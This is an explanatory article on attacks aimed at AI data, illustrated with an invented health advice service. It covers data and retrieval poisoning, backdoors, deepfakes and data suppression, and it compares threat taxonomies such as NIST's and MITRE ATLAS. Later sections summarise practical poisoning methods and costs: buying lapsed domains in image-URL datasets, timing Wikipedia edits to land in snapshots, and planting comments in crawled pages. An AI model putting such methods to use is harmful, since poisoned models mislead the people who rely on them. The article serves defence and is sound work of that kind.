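# Data poisoning, deepfakes and data suppression: attacks that target data rather than computer systems

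## How an attack on data differs from a break-in

Attacks on data are attempts to make an AI system fail, or serve somebody else's purpose, by tampering with the information the system works from. That information may be the text a model learned from, the pages it looks up before answering, a photograph or voice that a user sends, or the public records behind an answer. Computer security has mostly dealt with system intrusions, in which an attacker gains unauthorised access to computers, networks or accounts, or disables them. An attack on data may need no such access, so the computers can keep running as their owners intended while the output is wrong.

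Governments have begun to treat attacks on data as a separate subject. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners issued joint guidance on protecting AI data. CISA's notice, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), identifies risks in every phase from development to daily operation. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) lists the guidance's three main risks as weak points in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the data a system processes in use gradually becomes different from the data it was trained on. Drift can happen without an attacker, so a defender who finds bad data can't assume that someone planted it.

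### The pipeline of a health advice service

An AI pipeline is the chain from collecting data, through filtering, training and fine-tuning, to the documents and inputs that a deployed model uses. Suppose a public body runs a health advice service. Its engineers fine-tuned a language model on 1 million web documents, and the model searches an index of 200,000 pages before it answers. People can send photos or phone in, and the service relies on government health data such as outbreak counts. The service, its figures and everything that happens to it are invented.

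The engineers first collect the 1 million documents with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz (2026) writes that collection is typically the most exposed stage, because developers with limited resources use public datasets or gather internet material of unknown reliability. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, similarly write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that most organisations find it hard and expensive to collect and label enough data, so they use what is public or for sale.

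The next stage is curation, in which raw collected data is filtered, deduplicated and scored for quality to produce a training set. Curation often helps the defender, but Hershkovitz points out that it can also remove the surface irregularities that would have revealed tampering. If thirty pages on the service's list share the same odd layout, a person looking at them might wonder who made them, but that clue is lost once a script reduces the pages to plain text.

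In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its error on the training set. The service's engineers took a general model that another company had pre-trained on an enormous body of text and fine-tuned it on their own documents. People then rated sample answers, and further training used those ratings. Bad data can enter at any of these steps, and the service inherits any problems from the other company's pre-training. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller and more focused than pre-training collections, which in Hershkovitz's view makes them easier to influence. The weights don't store each document separately, so deleting a page from the training set afterwards doesn't remove its effect on the model.

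The engineers then test the model on questions with known answers. A well-made attack goes undetected because the poisoned model still performs normally on clean test data. In the extreme case, the attacker has planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary test questions don't reveal the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

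After launch, the service continues to refresh its index, draw on new government figures, and receive photos and calls all day. A team that checked its training set thoroughly in January may still give the model a false page in June.

### What each attack does to data

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. In a related attack, retrieval poisoning, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and instead plants documents that the deployed model will look up and rely on.

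An attacker can fabricate evidence with a deepfake, a realistic image, audio recording or video that is made or altered with AI and passed off as genuine. The model may have learned nothing false, and the software may handle the photo or call correctly, but the thing in the photo never existed or the caller is somebody else.

Data suppression means deliberately deleting, blocking or withholding true data so that people or models do not receive it. Unlike data poisoning and deepfakes, it need not introduce anything false, so a defender has to notice that true data is missing instead of looking for a bad item.

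### One stolen password and three attacks on data

Four hypothetical incidents at the service illustrate the difference. In the first, an attacker tricks an engineer into giving up a password, logs in and copies users' conversations. In the second, someone publishes plausible articles giving a wrong dosing interval for a children's painkiller on sites that the crawler visits, and the next round of fine-tuning includes them. In the third, a caller uses a cloned copy of a local doctor's voice to get the service to change a patient's medication note. In the fourth, a health ministry withdraws its table of regional measles cases because the numbers are embarrassing, so the index drops the page at its next refresh.

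| | Stolen password | Poisoned articles | Cloned voice | Withdrawn table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | An employee's account | A website that the crawler visits | A telephone | Authority over the source |
| What changes | Who can get in; private records leave | The training set, then the model's weights | One patient's note | A true page disappears from the index |
| Traces in the logs | A login from a strange place, a bulk download | Ordinary page downloads | An ordinary call, perhaps with a recording | One "page not found" entry, or none |
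| Can a patch fix it? | Mostly: new password, closed sessions, a second login check | No: clean the data and repair or retrain the model | No: call the doctor back on a known number | No: find another copy |
| Who notices first | Security staff | A pharmacist or a parent, perhaps months later | The real doctor, or the patient | A researcher who used the table, or nobody |

A break-in and an attack on data leave different logs because they use different kinds of access. Smith and Ingram list an intruder's traditional aims as gaining unauthorised access, acquiring greater privileges, moving through the network and carrying data out. Each of those steps breaks a rule stored in the system, so software can watch for it. Publishing an article or phoning the service breaks none of the service's rules, and the ministry is entitled to edit its own website. All three events are logged, but their records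 look like the thousands of harmless ones around them.

A patch can't fix the model in the painkiller case because patches replace faulty code, and none of the code is faulty. The training algorithm correctly fitted the model to the documents it received. Hershkovitz describes the available repairs as immature and costly. They include pruning, which removes parts of the network, and unlearning, which tries to cancel the effect of particular data. A new password doesn't fully repair a break-in either, since the attacker keeps the copied conversations. But it does end the attacker's access to the system, and no equally quick step removes an attacker's influence from a poisoned model.

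With no broken rule to watch for, the defender has to judge the content itself and will sometimes be wrong. A detector's true positive rate is the share of bad items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of good items it wrongly flags. Suppose 1,000 of the service's 1 million documents are poisoned, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 900 poisoned documents and misses 100, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones. A reviewer therefore reads about twelve flagged documents for every poisoned one found.

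Raising the true positive rate to 100% barely helps with that pile, because only 1,000 of the 10,990 flagged documents, or 9%, are then poisoned. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead helps much more, because 900 of the 1,899 flagged documents, or 47%, are then poisoned. When poison is rare, the false positive rate largely determines whether acting on the alarms is practical, and the true positive rate alone is a poor guide to a detector's usefulness.

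### Older warnings about false data

The idea that false input is an attack on a computer system predates today's AI by decades. In *What Is Information Warfare?*, written in the mid-1990s, the US defence analyst Martin Libicki distinguished ordinary hacking, which makes systems fail and stop, from what he called a semantic attack. A system under semantic attack appears to work correctly, but "it will generate answers at variance with reality". In one of his hypothetical examples, which is similar to the health advice service, a server gathers case histories from physicians and keeps recalculating which drugs work, and an attacker feeds it bad data to discredit one remedy or promote another.

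Libicki wasn't very worried. Few such servers existed, and he expected that by the time they were common, digital signatures and human oversight would remove the fakes. He also discussed an "information blockade", cutting a country off from foreign information, which he thought would hurt only a country that depended on it. This was a precursor of data suppression, and his condition still applies. The missing measles table harms the service to the extent that it has no other source.

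The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2000) took up the term in his newsletter, crediting Libicki, and sorted network attacks into physical attacks on wires and machines, syntactic attacks on the logic of software, and semantic attacks on the meaning that people give to content. His example was a hoax from that August. A forged email in the name of the company Emulex announced that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its earnings, and Internet Wire, a press release service, posted it without checking. The share price fell from $113 to $43, erasing $2.54 billion of market value, but recovered within hours once the hoax was exposed. The people who lost most had preprogrammed sell orders. Schneier thought programs were generally more vulnerable than people to such attacks, because they accept narrower input and have no way to corroborate it.

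He disagreed with Libicki about the solution and dismissed digital signatures and authentication as "cryptographic magic wands". His example of the Emulex email supports that claim poorly, because a check on the sender would have stopped it. The poisoned painkiller articles support it much better, because their author could sign every one with a genuine name and a valid key and the dosing interval would still be wrong.

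In 2015, the US government discovered the theft of 21.5 million personal records from systems that held background investigations. Months later, in September, Director of National Intelligence James Clapper (2015) told a House committee in *Worldwide Cyber Threats* that public discussion had focused on stolen and inaccessible information. He wrote that more operations might in future change information to compromise its accuracy "instead of deleting it or disrupting access to it". Just Security noted that the same warning appeared in that year's general threat assessment. According to GPS Daily, Clapper named both deletion and manipulation as the next step in his spoken remarks. Defense One (2015) reported that Admiral Michael Rogers, director of the National Security Agency, singled out "the use of cyber for manipulative, destructive purposes".

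The 2016 assessment, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The 2016 National Threat Assessment*, predicted that wider use of AI, in health care among other settings, would worsen the effects of altered data. It also described Chinese military doctrine as including modifying stored data, transmitting false data and manipulating the flow of information. These roughly correspond to poisoning, deepfakes and suppression.

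Clapper added the qualification that an attacker who alters data would have to get past the checks that institutions already run, such as market monitoring and clearing in finance. That is reassuring for a bank, but no equivalent of a clearing house checks documents scraped from the web.

More recently, Hershkovitz has argued that classic cyber operations usually require access to protected systems, and influence operations usually require people to see persuasive content. Poisoning requires neither, because it spreads through ordinary practices such as scraping public data and reusing open models. The person it harms may never see the planted material, as when a parent gets the wrong dosing interval from the service without having read any of the articles behind it.

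Hershkovitz's three-way contrast suits poisoning better than it suits the other attacks on data. He groups deepfakes with influence operations, which have to deceive a human audience, but an automated phone line can accept a cloned voice with no human listening. The contrast does not include suppression. He is also inconsistent about how real the danger is. In his summary he calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but in his chapter on training pipelines he calls such attacks on deployed language models "largely theoretical". The second description seems the safer one for attacks on the training of large commercial models, but it is less reassuring for a small service that fine-tunes on whatever its crawler collects.

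### Do the old categories already cover this?

A security specialist could fairly object that these attacks don't need a new vocabulary. The field has long classified harms as failures of confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data or a model is unaltered and correct) or availability (people can use the data or model when they need it). Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) apply all three categories to AI in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Poisoning that makes a model err on chosen questions, or that plants a backdoor, counts as a failure of integrity. Poisoning that ruins the model altogether counts as a failure of availability at the training stage.

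Schneier writes in Schneier on Security's *The Age of Integrity* that most attacks on AI systems are integrity attacks, among which he counts any manipulation of training data, model, input, output or feedback. Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* extends integrity to the completeness of data, which would also cover the missing measles table. Schneier argues that the profession has neglected integrity for far too long, and he repeated this at a San Francisco security conference in March 2026, according to SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026).

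The old words can describe the harm, but they cause problems when a defender uses them to decide what to protect. Their usual definitions assume a perimeter, a line between people who may change the data and people who may not. The *integrity* page in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects more than twenty definitions from official documents, and many depend on authorisation. Under a typical one, data has integrity if it has not been altered "in an unauthorized manner since it was created, transmitted ...". The painkiller articles meet that definition even though they were false from the start, because their author was entitled to write them and nobody has altered them since.

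Other definitions of integrity in the same glossary are broader. The most widely cited one refers to "improper" modification, and another requires only the preservation of original quality and accuracy. Vassilev, presenting NIST's work on attacks against AI, defines an integrity violation by its result, an incorrect model output, and does not mention permission. So the objection refutes the claim that integrity *cannot* cover poisoning.

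The usual integrity controls may not help. A project description entitled *Data Integrity* covers unauthorised insertion, deletion and modification in an organisation's own emails, employee files and financial records, and aims for quick recovery of data the organisation can trust. This approach suits a payroll database, but if the health service restores last month's backup of its training set, it restores the poisoned articles too.

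Availability has the same problem. Qi and colleagues define it as access and use on demand "by an authorized entity". When the ministry deletes its own table, the service's computers all still work and nobody has denied an authorised user anything. The service could not have kept the articles off the public web, and it has no authority over the ministry's decision. Finding out how far published threat lists, such as the one in *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), have adapted to this requires examining the lists themselves.

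Many attacks on data do begin with an intrusion. Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker with access to the system can achieve the same results as the mathematical attacks on models in the research literature, often more practically. For example, someone with an engineer's stolen password could edit the training set directly, without going through the crawler that collects the data. Changing the password would then stop further use of the stolen one but leave the altered data in place.

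Data can also be the means of a break-in. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The files exploited a flaw that lets code run when a user loads them. Smith and Ingram also cite a vulnerability in Microsoft 365's Copilot that could let the documents guiding the model's answers cause private data to leak. Planting such a document would be similar to retrieval poisoning, with a result like that of data theft.

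The same attack can be an intrusion for one organisation and an attack on data for another. If an attacker hacks a medical publisher and alters its pages, the publisher has suffered an intrusion. The health service, whose crawler then downloads the altered pages in the normal way, has suffered poisoning, and nothing unusual will appear in its own logs. If an attacker floods the ministry's web server until it stops responding, the ministry has suffered an intrusion, because its system is disabled, and the health service has suffered data suppression.

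Responders can distinguish an attack on data from an intrusion by checking whether harm would continue after the attacker has lost all access. If closing the account and fixing the software would stop further harm, the incident is an intrusion and the usual procedures apply. If a model would still give the wrong dose, or a table would still be missing, someone also has to repair the data.

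## What the threat taxonomies cover and leave out

An engineer at the health advice service who finds the false painkiller articles can consult a threat taxonomy, a published scheme that names and sorts threats, often with matching defences. The engineer describes the incident in the taxonomy's terms, finds the entry that fits, and reads the suggested defences. This works fairly well for data poisoning. For deepfakes, the answer depends heavily on which taxonomy the engineer uses, and taxonomies often have no entry for data suppression.

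### The scheme of 2006

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed an early taxonomy in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that learns to distinguish normal network traffic from break-ins. They reserved "attack" for actions against the learning system and "intrusion" for actions against a computer.

One taxonomy sorts attacks on machine learning by three properties. The first is influence. A causative attack alters training through the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or studies the learner. The second is specificity, which ranges from targeted (one case or a few) to indiscriminate. The third is the type of security violation. An integrity attack gets the learner to accept something harmful as normal, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes effectively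 unusable.

The painkiller articles are a causative, targeted attack on integrity, since one dosing interval goes wrong and everything else still works. Against such attacks, Barreno and colleagues suggested regularisation, which penalises complicated models so that a few odd documents have less influence, and randomisation, which makes it harder for the attacker to change the model's decision on a chosen case. They also proposed testing the trained system on known intrusions and variants of them, because an unusual number of misses could indicate tampering. The service could similarly test its model with a set of dosing questions, each phrased in several ways. They called these defences speculative and noted that a model that depends less on its training data also learns less from the good part of it.

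Later taxonomies of attacks on AI have largely kept this sense of availability, which concerns the learner's errors and not missing data.

### Looking up poisoning in the NIST taxonomy

The most detailed public taxonomy is NIST AI 100-2e2025, the March 2025 report by Vassilev and colleagues. It sorts attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. The painkiller case involves a generative system, which produces text or media, rather than a predictive one, which classifies or forecasts. The attack happens during training and aims to compromise the system's integrity. The attacker controls some of the training data and may know nothing about the model, which makes it a "black-box" attack.

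An index at the front of the report then gives an identifier. These are the main poisoning entries, with the defences that Vassilev and colleagues discuss for each.

| Entry | Identifier | What the attacker does | Defences | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Degrades the whole model | Watch accuracy; clean the training set; train so that outliers count for less | Watching accuracy reveals the damage only after training |
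| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Changes the output on a few chosen inputs | Access controls; cleaning and validation; provenance records; differential privacy | Very hard to stop; differential privacy can reduce accuracy |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Adds hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | Clean the training set; reconstruct the trigger; inspect and repair the model; certified defences | Most suit image classifiers with fixed triggers |
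| Clean-label poisoning and backdoors | NISTAML.012 and .021 | Supplies examples but can't choose their labels | As for data poisoning and backdoors | Two cleaning methods failed on malware classifiers |

Differential privacy limits how much any single document can affect the trained model. Clean-label attacks matter when someone other than the attacker labels the data, as when attackers submit files to a malware database and antivirus software labels them. The service's articles have no labels, so these attacks would matter more for a classifier that sorts users' photos.

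The painkiller articles fit targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) because they change a narrow set of answers and need no trigger. Vassilev and colleagues call this type "notoriously challenging to defend against". Access controls, the first defence listed for it, don't help because the articles came from the public web.

An identifier alone doesn't establish the attacker's goal. In the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues, NISTAML.013 heads the discussion of availability attacks on predictive systems, but the index lists it under both availability and integrity for generative systems. An incident record should therefore give the goal as well as the identifier. It should also give the report's edition, because NIST says on the report's web page that there is an error on page x, where the index begins, and that it will correct the error in a future revision. The web page lists no 2026 edition.

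NIST's taxonomy has no entry called retrieval poisoning. The closest is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. But a false page about measles can mislead the model without containing any instructions.

### The ID.me case and the wrong defences

Deepfakes have no entry in the NIST index either. They appear as an example of evasion, NISTAML.022, in which an attacker changes an input so that a deployed model misjudges it. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks used by several US state workforce agencies. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or submitted images and videos of somebody else to fraudulently claim pandemic unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues add a later case, in which federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man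 used wigs and fake driving licences to get through ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

The figure of 80,000 doesn't separate deepfakes from masks, so it is weak evidence of how common deepfakes were. But the case shows that an attacker can defeat a face check without knowing any machine learning.

Classifying deepfakes as evasion can lead engineers to the wrong defences. Research on evasion has concentrated on small changes to an input, such as noise that a person wouldn't notice, and the defences are designed for those changes. Adversarial training trains a model on altered examples with their correct labels. Randomised smoothing averages the model's predictions over noisy copies of the input, and formal verification tries to prove that limited changes can't alter the result. A deepfake needn't be a slightly altered version of a genuine photo, because the whole face may be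 synthetic. An engineer who looks up voice cloning, finds it listed under "evasion" and applies those three defences will have protected the service against small input changes rather than cloned voices.

### MITRE's ATLAS

The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue modelled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both group attackers' methods, called techniques, under their goals, called tactics. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, so a record that cites it should give the version.

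The wording of an entry can change what counts as an attack. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an older text of technique AML.T0020, describes modifying a dataset or its labels. In version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the technique is called Training Data Poisoning, and adversaries may "add, remove, or modify data samples", so somebody who secretly deletes documents from a training set now fits the definition. A related entry, MITRE's *Erode Dataset Integrity* (AML.T0059), covers manipulation that makes a dataset less useful, reduces trust in it and wastes its users' time.

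MITRE recommends recording each dataset's source and every modification to it (AML.M0025), and keeping an "AI bill of materials" that lists everything used to build the system (AML.M0023). For an index like the service's, it recommends filtering and validating retrieved documents before the model uses them, as part of AML.M0020.

ATLAS also labels each technique by maturity as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. These labels are at best a rough guide, because Training Data Poisoning is labeled Realized while Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000), which includes training a model on poisoned data, is labeled only Demonstrated.

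Some of the ATLAS case studies were tests or demonstrations, although CyberDefenders describe the case studies as real attacks on real systems, "not hypotheticals". Mitchell (2025) reports in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* that one came from the biometric company iProov, whose testers defeated a remote identity check in a test environment. Vassilev and colleagues point out that several malware evasion cases were researchers' demonstrations. These cases show that an attack can work, but counting them doesn't show how often criminals succeed.

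MITRE ATLAS handles deepfakes much better than the NIST index does, because it separates making a fake from using it. Making one is *Generate Deepfakes* (AML.T0088). Using one to fool a model, such as an automated identity check, falls under *Evade AI Model* (AML.T0015), while using one to fool a person falls under *Deepfake-Assisted Phishing* (AML.T0052.001), which includes cloned voices on the telephone. The matching defence, AML.M0034, is to run deepfake detectors on untrusted or user-provided data.

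ATT&CK, the older catalogue, now also covers some techniques that involve AI, so a security team can no longer assume that all of them are in ATLAS. In March 2026, MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) added fabricated audio and video as T1683.002, whether made by a person or an AI tool, and linked them to phishing and financial theft. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, current since October 13, added more AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques.

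### Lists for developers, agencies and disinformation researchers

OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a list of ten main risks for applications that use language models. The 2025 edition lists poisoning as LLM04. Retrieval poisoning falls under LLM08, which concerns weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that many systems use to search their documents. None of the ten headings mentions deepfakes or missing data. LLM09, "Misinformation", is about false statements that the model itself produces.

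The May 2025 guidance on AI data security from CISA, the NSA and their partners gives recommendations but has no attack identifiers. Poisoning falls under two of its three main risks. The NSA, the FBI and CISA had covered fabricated media separately in *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations* (2023), which presents deepfakes as tools for fraud and disinformation. NIST similarly covers synthetic content in a separate report, AI 100-4 (November 2024), which describes ways to label, trace and detect it.

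ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes an annual threat landscape report based on recent incidents. Its 2022 edition put deepfakes under disinformation and counted internet outages and rerouted traffic as threats to availability. These availability threats are closer to data suppression than anything in the NIST index, because the harm is that information doesn't arrive.

DISARM is an open framework for describing influence campaigns. DISARM Foundation's *Develop AI-Generated Videos (Deepfakes)* lists these videos as T0087.001, but the entry had no countermeasures in February 2025. DISARM covers suppression more directly than the AI schemes do, because its techniques include deleting opposing content (T0123.001) and blocking content (T0123.002). However, it places both under offensive cyber operations, a category that doesn't fit cases where a ministry edits its own website.

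The table compares what the schemes offer on detecting and mitigating each threat.

| Taxonomy or guidance | Data poisoning | Deepfakes | Data suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Detection: test on known bad cases. Mitigation: regularisation, randomisation | No entry | No entry |
| NIST AI 100-2, 2025 | Detection: accuracy, outliers, model inspection. Mitigation: cleaning, robust training, model repair | An example of evasion, with evasion's defences | No entry |
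| MITRE ATLAS, July 2026 | Detection: check the dataset's recorded history. Mitigation: provenance, bill of materials | Detection: AML.M0034. Mitigation: block what the detector flags | Removing training samples counts as poisoning; a dataset history can reveal it |
| OWASP list, 2025 | Detection: watch training and outputs. Mitigation: vet suppliers, track data origins | No heading | No heading |
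| CISA, NSA and partners, May 2025 | Detection: look for anomalies. Mitigation: provenance, digital signatures | Not a main risk; separate 2023 sheet | Not a main risk |
| NIST AI 100-4, 2024 | Outside its subject | Detection: look for watermarks and traces of synthesis. Mitigation: labels, provenance | Outside its subject |
| DISARM | Outside its main subject | Names the technique; no countermeasures in the video entry | Names deletion and blocking as techniques |

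### Is the gap on suppression an oversight?

In describing how an attacker can control training data, Vassilev and colleagues mention "inserting or modifying training samples" but not deletion. Suppose a dishonest contractor removes every document about one side effect of a drug from the service's training set. Each remaining document is genuine and unaltered, yet the model may learn that the drug is safer than it is. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, which is about AI that monitors systems for attacks, comes closer to this case. It counts biased sampling that "suppresses rare-but-critical signatures" as a form of poisoning.

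The NIST category of "availability" attacks doesn't cover this gap. These attacks prevent people from getting timely and reliable service from the AI system, and when carried out by poisoning, they degrade the model on all inputs. Vassilev and colleagues write that defenders can usually detect such poisoning by monitoring standard performance measures. But suppose the service's index loses all 40 of its pages on measles (another invented figure), which make up 0.02% of its 200,000 pages. If a test of 500 questions has one on measles, the score falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the model passes even though everybody who asks about measles gets a poor answer.

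Still, NIST had reasons to limit its taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues set out to classify attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They left conventional attacks on computer platforms to other taxonomies and said they weren't attempting an exhaustive survey. Neither a deepfake that deceives a human receptionist nor a ministry that withdraws an embarrassing table exploits a learning algorithm. A taxonomy of every disappearance of public information would have to include censorship, budget cuts and broken links, most of which an engineer trying to secure a model could do little about.

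That argument is convincing for deepfakes aimed at people, especially since NIST covers synthetic media in another report, but it doesn't explain why deletion from a training set is missing. The contractor controls part of the training data, a capability NIST already lists, and deleting documents may have the same effect on the model as adding false ones. This looks like an oversight, which MITRE fixed in ATLAS with just the word "remove".

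It is sensible to leave data suppression, such as the withdrawal of a table, out of a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. But the NIST reports include a companion report on synthetic media and none on suppression, so a defender who treats these lists as complete may conclude that nobody needs to watch for missing sources.

### Dividing the work between teams

Organisations often divide work according to the threat taxonomies they use. If somebody phones with a cloned voice, the AI security team may call it evasion, the network security team may call it phishing, and the fraud team may call it impersonation. Each can plausibly assume that another team is handling it. In the ID.me case the aim was benefit fraud, so the people who knew which claims looked suspicious were as important as those who understood face recognition. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has started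 to address this overlap. CTID's *Blog Posts* include an introduction to the MITRE Fight Fraud Framework, which gives fraud and security staff a common description of criminals' methods.

Teams may not recognize data suppression as an incident. A data engineer who sees a "page not found" message might assume routine maintenance and remove the dead link without telling the security team, which would have no category for it anyway. The service can write its own entry for suppression, with a local identifier, a named owner and a rule that a person must approve the removal of any missing government page from the index.

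### Three incidents at the service

With that local entry in place, the engineer can name each of the three attacks on data and assign it a first defence and an owner. These assignments are judgements, and another organisation might divide the work differently.

| Incident | NIST AI 100-2 | MITRE ATLAS | First response | Lead team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned painkiller articles | Targeted poisoning, NISTAML.024 | AML.T0020 | Trace the articles' source, then clean the training set | Data, with security |
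| Cloned doctor's voice | Evasion, NISTAML.022, only if a model checks the voice | AML.T0088, with AML.T0015 or AML.T0052.001 | Call the doctor back; run a detector on any recording | Fraud |
| Withdrawn measles table | No entry | AML.T0020 only if someone removes it from training data | Use the local entry; look for another copy | Data |

The painkiller articles may need a second classification. If the crawler also put them in the search index, a search can still return the wrong dosing interval after the training set is cleaned and the model retrained. In that case, the engineer should also record retrieval poisoning, using OWASP's LLM08 or the ATLAS technique Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066), and check the index separately.

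How to classify the cloned-voice call depends on who or what accepted the caller as the doctor. If voice-recognition software did, AML.T0015 applies and the software needs attention. If a staff member did, AML.T0052.001 applies, and better software may not help unless staff also change how they confirm requests. If the phone line never checked identity, the caller didn't need the clone, and the service has an access-control fault that a deepfake detector won't fix.

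In the measles example, whether AML.T0020 applies depends on where the removed data was. If the ministry withdraws the table from its website, AML.T0020 doesn't fit, because the service used the table only for retrieval. If the service had also trained on a copy and an insider deleted that copy before the next round of fine-tuning, AML.T0020 would fit exactly. Users might get the same outdated case count either way, but after an insider's deletion the service could check its own records to find out who deleted the data, and could restore it from a backup.

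## Working out who can poison training data and how much it takes

Whether somebody could repeat the attack behind the painkiller articles depends on who can write to the sources of the training data and how many documents they would have to insert. Researchers have roughly estimated both since 2023, and their estimates are lower than earlier researchers had assumed.

### Who can write to each source

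Most of the people in this table need no access to the AI developer's computers.

| Source | Who can change it | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary websites | The owner, and anyone the site allows to comment | The crawler has to visit, and curation has to keep the page |
| Wikis | Any editor | Other editors undo bad changes, often within minutes |
| Web addresses listed in a published dataset | Whoever buys an address after its registration lapses | Only people who download the data afterwards receive the change |
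| Labels and ratings | Labelling staff and contractors | Vetting, and comparison with other people's labels |
| User feedback | Any user, if the system learns from it | Limits on how much one account counts |
| Shared datasets and code | Whoever uploads them | Whatever checks the downloader runs |

The health service's 1 million documents all came from websites, and its later training used people's ratings of sample answers, so at least the first and fourth rows apply to it.

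An attacker can add text to someone else's website by posting a comment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in large training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then put test comments into stored copies of such pages. When software reduced the pages to plain text, 71.9% of the comments remained, and 5.5% of those got through a public curation pipeline. Multiplying the three shares gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page puts a poisoned document in the training set.

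At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents has to try about 190,000 pages. But that rate counts pages without comments as failed attempts, and an attacker who skipped them would need to try only about 6,300. Both numbers may be too low, because Graf and colleagues worked from stored copies of pages, which don't show a site's defences against bots, and posted nothing on live sites. Advertisements wouldn't work for poisoning, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

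### What $60 buys

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already edit the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could do this and what it would cost.

Carlini and colleagues first describe an attack on datasets distributed as lists. For reasons of copyright, privacy and storage, the publishers of many image datasets release only web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures themselves. If a domain name in one of these addresses expires, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the same address. The next person to download the dataset then gets the new picture with the old caption. They call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the downloader see different data.

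They examined ten such datasets and found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. For LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is about 40,000. Even new datasets are exposed, because some addresses can lapse before the dataset is published. The publisher of COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect its addresses, and on the day the dataset came out, an attacker could have spent $1,000 to buy the lapsed ones behind 0.1% of its images.

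To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed addresses per dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M, choosing images whose addresses would have cost $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a newly trained model mislabel a chosen image in 60% of cases. In a second test, replacing the same number of images made a filter for explicit content flag a chosen image in more than 90% of cases.

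The health service could have the same problem if its engineers keep a list of the web pages they used in January and download them again for the next round of fine-tuning. If a clinic on the list has since closed and let its web address lapse, the address's new owner controls the text that the engineers download as the clinic's advice.

The second attack uses Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots, which can preserve a bad edit even if it is removed from the live page moments later. Snapshots copy articles in a fixed order, so an outsider can predict when a given article will be copied, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could get into 6.5% of English articles, though they acknowledge that limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive accounts would keep a real attacker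 well below that. Of the other language editions they studied, 63% were easier to poison than the English one.

They also proposed two defenses. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied trusted editors' corrections before release, the share of bad edits it catches would rise from about 50% to 90%. For image lists, the publisher can add a digital fingerprint of every picture so that downloaders can reject changed ones, and six datasets now include these fingerprints. But a strict check also rejects pictures with harmless changes. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million pictures were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints, so the check would discard the rest. Most of the mismatches arose because sites had resized or re-encoded the pictures.

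The researchers checked two datasets for signs that somebody had already bought addresses to poison them, and found only a speculator showing advertisements.

### Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal

Vassilev and colleagues describe three real cases of a different kind. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that kept learning from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let their later messages through. In the third case, an attacker targeted VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, by submitting many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform. This caused that family to be misclassified.

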